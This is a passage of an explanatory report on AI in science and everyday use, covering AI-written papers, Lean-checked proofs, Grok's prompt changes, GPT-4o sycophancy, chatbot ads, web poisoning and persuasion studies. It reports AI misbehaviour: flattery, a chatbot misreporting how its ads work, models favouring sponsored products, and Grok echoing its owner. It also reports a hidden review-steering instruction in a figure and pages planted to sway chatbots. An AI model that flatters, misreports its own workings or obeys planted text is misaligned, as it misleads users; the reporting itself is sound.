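The other question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words associated with it. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, called the measure potentially circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. He also noted that the paper lacked a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, which is needed to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of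 extra training.

A careful outsider might have noticed the claim of general impossibility based on a few failures, or the two conflicting descriptions of the test. The outsider would probably have missed the copied method and the omitted comparison, because spotting them requires knowledge that the agents' papers don't contain. The papers otherwise gave little reason for suspicion. They listed their limitations at length, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in them.

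AI reviewers found many of the same faults but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the tool would have recognised a good one. An outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts. Authors can also manipulate such tools. Retraction Watch describes a published paper with an instruction to give "a balanced but ultimately good review" hidden in one of its figures, in tiny type that matched the background.

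Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who ran the test also disclose their known view that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when given the TabPFN task, but both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores may soon be out of date. The faults the researchers found are still a useful list of what to look for.

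### What a Lean proof guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that software can check every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and whether or not anyone understands it. An author can leave a gap by writing the word "sorry", so readers check that a file contains none. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 contained none.

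If such a file passes and adds no axioms of its own, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the formal definitions. But a reader can still misunderstand the statement. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the whole numbers from zero upwards so that it stops at zero, and will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid for that definition, but not for ordinary subtraction. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. Similarly, if the technical conditions of a long theorem contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

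An expert using Lean can skip thousands of lines of proof but still has to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses.

The written paper may also differ from the formal proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a paper claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the paper's argument would have been wrong.

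Checking a proof in Lean also can't show who deserves credit for it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

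OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and its other coverage explain that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

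Infobae reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. For these, reviewers mainly need to check whether the formal statements match the intended results. The others are claims awaiting review, like any preprint, except that no author has worked through the argument and can answer questions about it. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and accepts that some unformalised results may have faults. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

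A proof can be wrong even when OpenAI is confident in it. In February 2026 one of the company's models attempted ten research-level problems whose solutions the organisers had kept private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts rejected one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about, and after hearing from experts the company considered at least five of the others likely to be correct. The October model is probably much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of its error rate.

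Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Outsiders can't estimate from the successes alone how often the model writes a convincing but false proof for a problem it hasn't solved. Suppose the model really solved 350 of the 4,000 problems. If it wrote such a proof for one in 50 of the others, there would be 73 false proofs, and 17% of the claimed solutions would be wrong. At a rate of one in 500, only 2% would be wrong.

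Reviewing everything by hand would take a long time. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that Constantin Kogler, a young mathematician, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 20 person-days per group of results, one person would need about 7,400 working days, or 30 years, to review all 372 groups. Experts in the right field might be faster, but even they find some manuscripts hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

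An unchecked proof can do harm even if it is right. Bañuelos points out that a young researcher whose problem appears in the collection doesn't know whether to drop it or carry on, and can lose years to that doubt.

OpenAI has since gone further in withholding evidence. On 26 October it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but it is keeping the 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with them. Others therefore can't check the proof yet.

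### Data, code and replication

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, because their claims are about the world and no program can derive them from axioms. Open data, rerunnable code and replication provide some of the same checking, and they catch different errors.

Open data let others look for numbers that can't be right. One psychology paper reported that 1,923 people had done work tasks with AI. A specialist noticed that the bars in one of its charts didn't match their labels. Retraction Watch reports that the journal retracted the paper after its only author, the head of an AI company, refused to share the data with the editors.

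Rerunning a paper's code shows whether the reported results follow from the data. Like a check in Lean, this can't show whether the results answer the research question. The agents in the NeurIPS test wrote a script that reproduced every result in their papers, and anyone who ran it would have confirmed the numbers behind the claim that no internal signal works. But AI is making this check easier. Kirgis and colleagues report that models can now reproduce published computational research far better than two years ago.

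Replication means collecting new data to see whether the finding holds. It can expose a faulty measurement or a lucky sample that rerunning the original analysis would miss. It is usually the slowest check, because AI can't speed up a clinical trial or a growing season the way it speeds up writing papers. If AI produces many more findings, a larger share will probably go unreplicated.

### Understanding less while producing more

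Even correct results may leave scientists worse off if nobody understands them. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI can make researchers think they understand more than they do. In what they call an illusion of explanatory depth, a researcher mistakes the tool's ability to predict something for her own ability to explain it. Researchers may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. They may also treat AI as free of any point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

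Hardwig's argument suggests the reply that scientists already rely on work they can't follow, as the 99 physicists on the particle physics paper he discusses did without disaster. Messeri and Crockett could answer that each part of that experiment had someone who understood it. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts may not yet be understood by anyone. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement that raised a similar worry about solutions detached from human understanding.

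Messeri and Crockett make a conceptual argument, but researchers can test its claim about narrower exploration. Hao and colleagues did so in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), a study in Nature of tens of millions of papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers that had used AI, and compared the range of topics in these papers with the range in other papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but the AI papers covered a somewhat narrower range of topics. The researchers suggest that AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data.

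This is a correlation, and scientists in data-rich fields may have had more reason to adopt AI. Concentrating on those fields may also be sensible while a method is new. A narrower range among AI papers doesn't mean that science as a whole covers less, since other scientists are still working on other topics. Most of the papers also predate chatbots and used older methods, such as programs that classify images, so the study provides little evidence about researchers who ask a language model what to read or study next.

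There is some direct evidence about what chatbots suggest reading. Zhao and colleagues examined the real references in papers that also contained invented ones. A chatbot had probably suggested many of the real references too. Compared with the references in similar papers, they were more often to work by researchers who were already productive and highly cited. Checking that every reference exists would not reveal this pattern.

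## Who else can change what the system says?

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question a week apart may get different answers even if the facts haven't changed. The provider may have altered the model or its instructions. An advertiser may have paid to appear beside the answer, a government may have set rules about what the model can say, and a stranger may have published a page that the search software picks up. The woman with the blood pressure tablets would probably not notice any of these changes.

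### Two changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to people on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok started posting about "white genocide" in South Africa without citing any research or sources. xAI's explanation, which IT-Online reprinted, was that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

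xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change. It also promised stricter reviews of changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Two months later Grok praised Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI instead blamed an update on the night of 7 July, which it said had brought back old instructions that stayed live for 16 hours. Dataconomy reports that these included "tell it like it is" and an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the system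 and published the new prompt.

Publishing the file helped outsiders a little, since Czopek could quote the new line. But if xAI's account is right, the harmful instructions came from code elsewhere in the system, and someone reading the published file would not have found them. Outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed, or how much was due to training.

That same month xAI found a bias that nobody seems to have written into the instructions. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked the newly released Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match theirs. xAI changed the prompt again.

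People noticed these faults quickly because Grok posts its replies in public. A political claim inserted into a chatbot's private conversations could go unnoticed for longer, especially if it were less bizarre.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

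OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI has it write many responses and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

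A small example with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. Suppose the woman writes, "Ibuprofen is fine with my tablets, isn't it?", and it isn't. The model could correct her or agree. An automatic checker, which is only moderately good at spotting errors, gives the correction 0.8 for accuracy and the agreement 0.6. Users would approve of the correction 50% of the time and of the agreement 80% of the time. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

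correction: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

agreement: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w.

Training favours the correction as long as w is below 0.4. At w = 0.3, the correction scores 0.71 and the answer she hopes to hear scores 0.66. At w = 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, so training favours telling her what she hopes to hear. This can happen without anyone intending it, even though accuracy is still rewarded. The problem gets worse where people most want a particular answer, and where the checker is weak, because the two accuracy scores are then closer together.

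People seem to reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that leading models endorsed users' actions more often than other people did. Participants who received flattering replies rated them more highly and trusted the model more. A provider that trains on such ratings, or keeps whichever version users prefer, will tend to get a more flattering model.

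Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because it did well on the standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The company also repeated its mistake of relying on approval, this time in deciding whether to release a model whose fault was seeking it.

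OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a release, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

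OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but outsiders can't rerun the training to check it. It also describes an extreme case, in which the flattery was obvious enough to become a joke and lasted a few days. A model that gives in slightly too often when a user insists might stay in service for months.

### Advertising beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By early November the ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to MediaNews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu* (2026). The ads appear for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, tried about 50,000 commercial questions in July and saw an ad with 26% of them.

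In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. It labels ads as sponsored, keeps them visually separate from the answer, and gives advertisers only totals such as the number of clicks. But it uses the conversation and, by default, past chats to choose which ad to show.

Google shows ads in its AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. In February, Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* reported that Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads. It also reported that the head of Google DeepMind had said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini chatbot, which is a much weaker commitment than Anthropic's.

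OpenAI has already changed part of its original promise. Its February announcement still says that ads can't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health, but in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default around medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. OpenAI still bars ads from conversations about a user's own health, so none should appear with the woman's question. SE Ranking saw ads with 29% of its healthcare questions, but these were commercial queries, and the rules may not protect any of them. A user who relied on the February announcement would be out of date, though none of this evidence shows that ads altered an answer.

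Users can't rely on a chatbot to explain how it shows ads. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter asked ChatGPT why she saw no ads. It replied that ads appeared only on phones and made a chart to go with this explanation. OpenAI confirmed that the explanation was untrue.

### Testing whether ads change answers

Two sets of experiments show what could happen if the separation failed. In one, Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The instructions mentioned the company's interest in selling the sponsored flight but did not order the model to pick it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a re-examination of the experiment, reports that most of the models recommended the more expensive flight. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt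 termel?* (2026) adds the researchers' caveat that ChatGPT's current ads sit outside the text the model writes, so they can't yet cause this kind of bias in the same way.

The other experiment is closer to the woman's situation. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York gave 33 medical cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes with a clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35.0% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from zero to 100%. On average, the ad changed the choices of Google's models most and those of Anthropic's hardly at all.

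The ads generally didn't sway the models toward drugs that lacked evidence or were clearly worse. They influenced answers when several treatments were reasonable. This influence is hard to detect because a doctor reviewing the answer would find nothing wrong with it. According to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026), the models mentioned the ad as part of their reasoning in only 30% of responses.

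Neither experiment tests OpenAI's promise directly, because in both the model read the commercial material before it answered. If ChatGPT's model never sees the ad, the ad can't affect the answer in this way, and OpenAI could easily keep its promise. The risk seems greater with AI agents, which read whatever their tools return. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that already deliver ads to agents through those tools. An agent reads an ad among its search results before it answers, just as the model in the experiment read the drug ad placed above the case.

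A small bias in ChatGPT would be hard for outsiders to measure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request, so one surprising recommendation is weak evidence of bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the drug experiment, from 35% to 47.6%, an auditor would need roughly 240 answers with the ad and 240 without it. Comparing a free account with a paid one, which has no ads, would not show whether the ads caused a difference, since the two accounts may use different models.

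One indirect sign is Kaiser and Schulze's estimate that unpaid visits from ChatGPT to 1,898 shops and other sites fell by about 6% to 8% after ads arrived. Search Engine Journal describes their working paper in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*. But four of the five groups of countries they studied failed a check on whether their trends had matched the comparison group's before the ads arrived. Even a real fall could mean only that people clicked on the ads instead of the unpaid links.

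The same audit found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, with phrases like "if I had to buy just one", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Even when no advertiser is involved, a chatbot that says it prefers one phone and names a different one the next time gives people a false idea of how firm its advice is.

### Governments

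China regulates the content of AI answers directly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that undermines state power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, reporters found that it declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can see a refusal, but an answer that leaves out a fact or adopts the official wording is harder to recognise, particularly for someone who asked because they knew little about the subject.

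The rules don't apply abroad, but they can still affect what a model says there. A refusal that comes from training is part of the model and remains in downloaded copies, while one that comes from a filter on the company's own servers does not.

In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Unlike the Chinese rules, the order governs government purchasing and does not tell companies what their public chatbots may say. It could still affect the public, because a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers. Much would depend on who decides what counts as neutral. A model may be neutral if it declines to take sides on questions of values,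 but it becomes less accurate if it also declines to state unwelcome findings.

### Pages written for machines

Anyone who can publish on the Web can influence a chatbot that searches it, sometimes by accident. In July 2025, people asked Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the Web, found a viral joke in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. Many of the sources that AI answers use are sites where anyone can post. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in the check of Google's AI Overviews described earlier.

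Others deliberately try to influence what AI systems say. A group of websites known as the Pravda network republishes huge quantities of Russian state propaganda in many languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect that they are meant for search engines and AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. A study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, published later that year in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that chatbots rarely did so, and mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered.

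These findings conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard built its questions around false stories the network had spread, so its result is a better measure of the worst case than of ordinary questions. Planted pages compete with many good ones on a widely reported subject, but they may be all the search software finds on an obscure one.

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single web page can be enough to change what AI systems say. He published invented claims about his skill at eating hot dogs on his own website, and ChatGPT and Google's AI answers soon repeated them. No reputable page contradicted him because nobody else had written about the subject. A small company that wants to praise its own product or smear a local rival may also find that no other page contradicts it.

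For the woman, this is fairly reassuring about ibuprofen, because hospitals and regulators have published thousands of pages on it. It is less reassuring about a new food supplement that only its seller has described.

### When someone tells a model to persuade

The changes described so far affect what information people receive, but whoever writes a model's instructions can also tell it to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, measured how well this works in three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. They compared the ratings with those of people who had no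 such conversation.

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers then looked at what made some models and instructions more persuasive:

- Ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points.
- Information about the person the model was talking to added less than half a point on average.
- An instruction to argue with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

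Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. They were about the same size, so the difference came from the later stages of training. An ordinary update under the same product name therefore changed the model's persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The newer version was also less accurate than the older one, with a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, according to another model's ratings, which agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

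The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the model was. A model that has to produce 25 facts in favour of one side probably runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones. But lying doesn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive.

Kobi Hackenburg then worked with a partly different team to compare AI with skilled people. Their preprint, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, was first posted in June and has since been revised. In the study, human persuaders and AI models discussed ten British policy questions with members of the public by text. The debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the questions, had three weeks'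 notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

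The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This cut its lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI results in each study. (The 4.6 in the table is a pooled estimate.) The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

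The readers could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had made things up. They also felt they had learned something as often from false claims as from true ones. This fits the finding in an earlier section that longer explanations make people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

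The effect on behaviour was larger, though the stakes were small. In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

Much of this had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers asked participants about their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change many people's politics permanently, but nobody yet knows what happens when someone talks to the same system every day.

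The study conditions are another reason not to read these numbers as a forecast. The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation with a stranger, and the researchers did not tell them whether it was a person or a machine. Most people would not spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. The experiments also provide little evidence about models that have no instruction to persuade. They do show that a model with a hidden instruction can persuade people without their noticing the false claims it makes.

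### What a user can control

In ChatGPT, a user can turn off personalised ads, or avoid ads altogether by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages each day. She can also change how she asks. *Just Ask for a Table* reports, in its full title, that a short request defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table presumably helps because it puts the price of the cheap flight next to that of the sponsored one, so she can choose for herself. None of these steps would have protected her from the GPT-4o update.

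She can choose another provider, which is probably her best protection against advertising, since some have promised not to carry it. She can also compare providers' answers. If one chatbot's answers on a subject change after an update and a competitor's don't, she has a reason to look further. But every provider can change its model, and her only way to hold one to a promise is to leave.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. Only the copy's owner can change it or insert an instruction or an ad, which rules out a repeat of the Grok and GPT-4o cases. But the copy keeps whatever the original developer trained into it, and if it searches the Web it will still find planted pages. She also has to trust whoever supplied the copy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small open model, of a kind that can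 run on a laptop, and added a program that picked the most persuasive of several replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as that of a leading model of the time.

### Who can check the published rules

Some providers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. People can use these rules to know what to expect from a model and to judge whether it has misbehaved by its maker's own standard. After the GPT-4o update, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI accepted that the model had gone against it, and admitted that stating its goals was not enough without good tests of whether the model met them.

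Only the provider can check compliance fully, because it has the training data, the reward signals, the complete instructions and the records of real conversations. Outsiders can question the model and compare its answers with the rules. This is enough to expose a gross breach, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules are being followed, because a fault may appear only with certain users, on certain topics or for a few hours. The instructions that led to the posts about Hitler, for example, were live for less than a day.

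Researchers may not be testing the product that people use. They often send questions through a programming interface, or API, because it is cheaper and easier to automate than the website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the two and found that, for the same question, the sources shown by ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of their domains on average. For Gemini the overlap was 15%. If a test through the API finds no problem, that is therefore limited evidence about what the woman sees on her phone.

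Better checks would need access that providers mostly don't give outsiders now, such as a record of every change to the model and its instructions, or permission for an independent auditor to run the public product with and without ads. The drug researchers similarly suggested that developers test their systems both ways. An auditor with that access could learn within a day whether ads change ChatGPT's answers. For now, users have to rely on OpenAI's statement that they don't, which may well be true.

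## Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

Skills fade without practice, and people practice less when a tool does the work for them. A hospital pharmacist who consults a chatbot fifty times a day can manage without it now, but perhaps not after five years of asking it instead of remembering. News coverage tends to present studies of this harm as evidence that people are "getting worse", a phrase that covers three different effects.

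People who rely on AI can lose a skill they once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. They can also fail to acquire a skill because the tool did the work while they were supposed to be learning, or still have the skill but try less hard once the tool is gone. A bad score on an unaided test could reflect any of these, but the consequences differ. A drop in effort may be over by the next morning, and a rusty skill may come back with practice, but someone who never learned the skill would still have to learn it.

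To show that relying on AI erodes a skill, researchers have to test the same people without the tool before and after a period of use, and compare them with people who did not use it. Suppose doctors at one hospital find growths in 28% of patients before the hospital introduces an AI system, and in 22% when they work without it afterwards. If the rate at a hospital with no AI fell from 28% to 25% over the same months, AI could account for only three of the six percentage points.

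Researchers can find out whether AI keeps beginners from acquiring a skill by randomly assigning them to learn with or without AI and then testing them all without it, preferably weeks later. To find out whether people try less, researchers need a measure of effort that does not depend on ability, such as how often someone skips a problem.

Thinking less while using AI doesn't by itself show that people lose skills. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, mentions brain imaging studies that found lower activity in people working with AI. Someone using a calculator presumably thinks less about long division too, but that doesn't show whether they could still do it by hand.

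### Trying less after the help disappears

The best evidence on effort comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some could use an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

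Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The session took about 15 minutes. The table shows what people did on the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved in control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped in control group |
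|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who could not do fractions at all. This worked in the control group, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could copy the AI's answers and stay in. The rule and a check for inattentive participants together removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group.

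This difference could explain most of the gap between the groups. If both groups began with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have failed the test that the control group had to pass. Suppose those 44 solved none of the final problems, and the other 141 did exactly as well as the control group. The AI group's average would then be 141/185 × 74%, or about 56%, which is close to the observed average, even though the AI had harmed nobody. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility makes the first experiment weak evidence by itself.

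Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped anyone who solved none. The exclusion rates were now similar, at 12% in the AI group and 13% in the control group. The control group also got a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, so both groups lost an aid. The gap in solve rates shrank to 6 percentage points. It was still statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the rise in skipping was not (p = 0.24).

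In the third experiment, people answered questions about pairs of short texts, five with the assistant and three without. Both differences were significant, even though this was the smallest of the three studies. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. The additional skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap in each experiment (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). The rest comes from wrong answers by people who attempted the problem but were careless or could not do it.

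Part of the gap between the groups is probably due to practice that the AI group missed, which is a failure to learn rather than a loss of effort. Missed practice is a likelier explanation for some of the wrong answers than forgetting, because people don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had copied answers, and one of the three final fraction problems was a repeat from the practice stage.

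Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the skipping. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they are capable of. Both are plausible, but people may also have skipped because they were irritated at losing a helper halfway through a job that paid the same either way. Repeating the experiment with a bonus for each right answer would show whether people can still make the effort when they have a reason to.

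The researchers tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts even an hour. *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), an agency report in the South China Morning Post in July, said that AI use had diminished participants' results "in the long run", which the experiments did not measure. The study was still under peer review at the time.

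### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of participants in the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

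This comparison suggests that asking for hints is harmless, but the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had used AI. That 12-point gap must come mostly from existing differences between the people or from chance. The two groups had not differed significantly on the three easy pretest problems, so the pretest could also have missed a difference between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers. Only an experiment that assigns people to receive either hints or answers can settle this, as a trial in Turkish schools did.

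### Doctors who look for polyps

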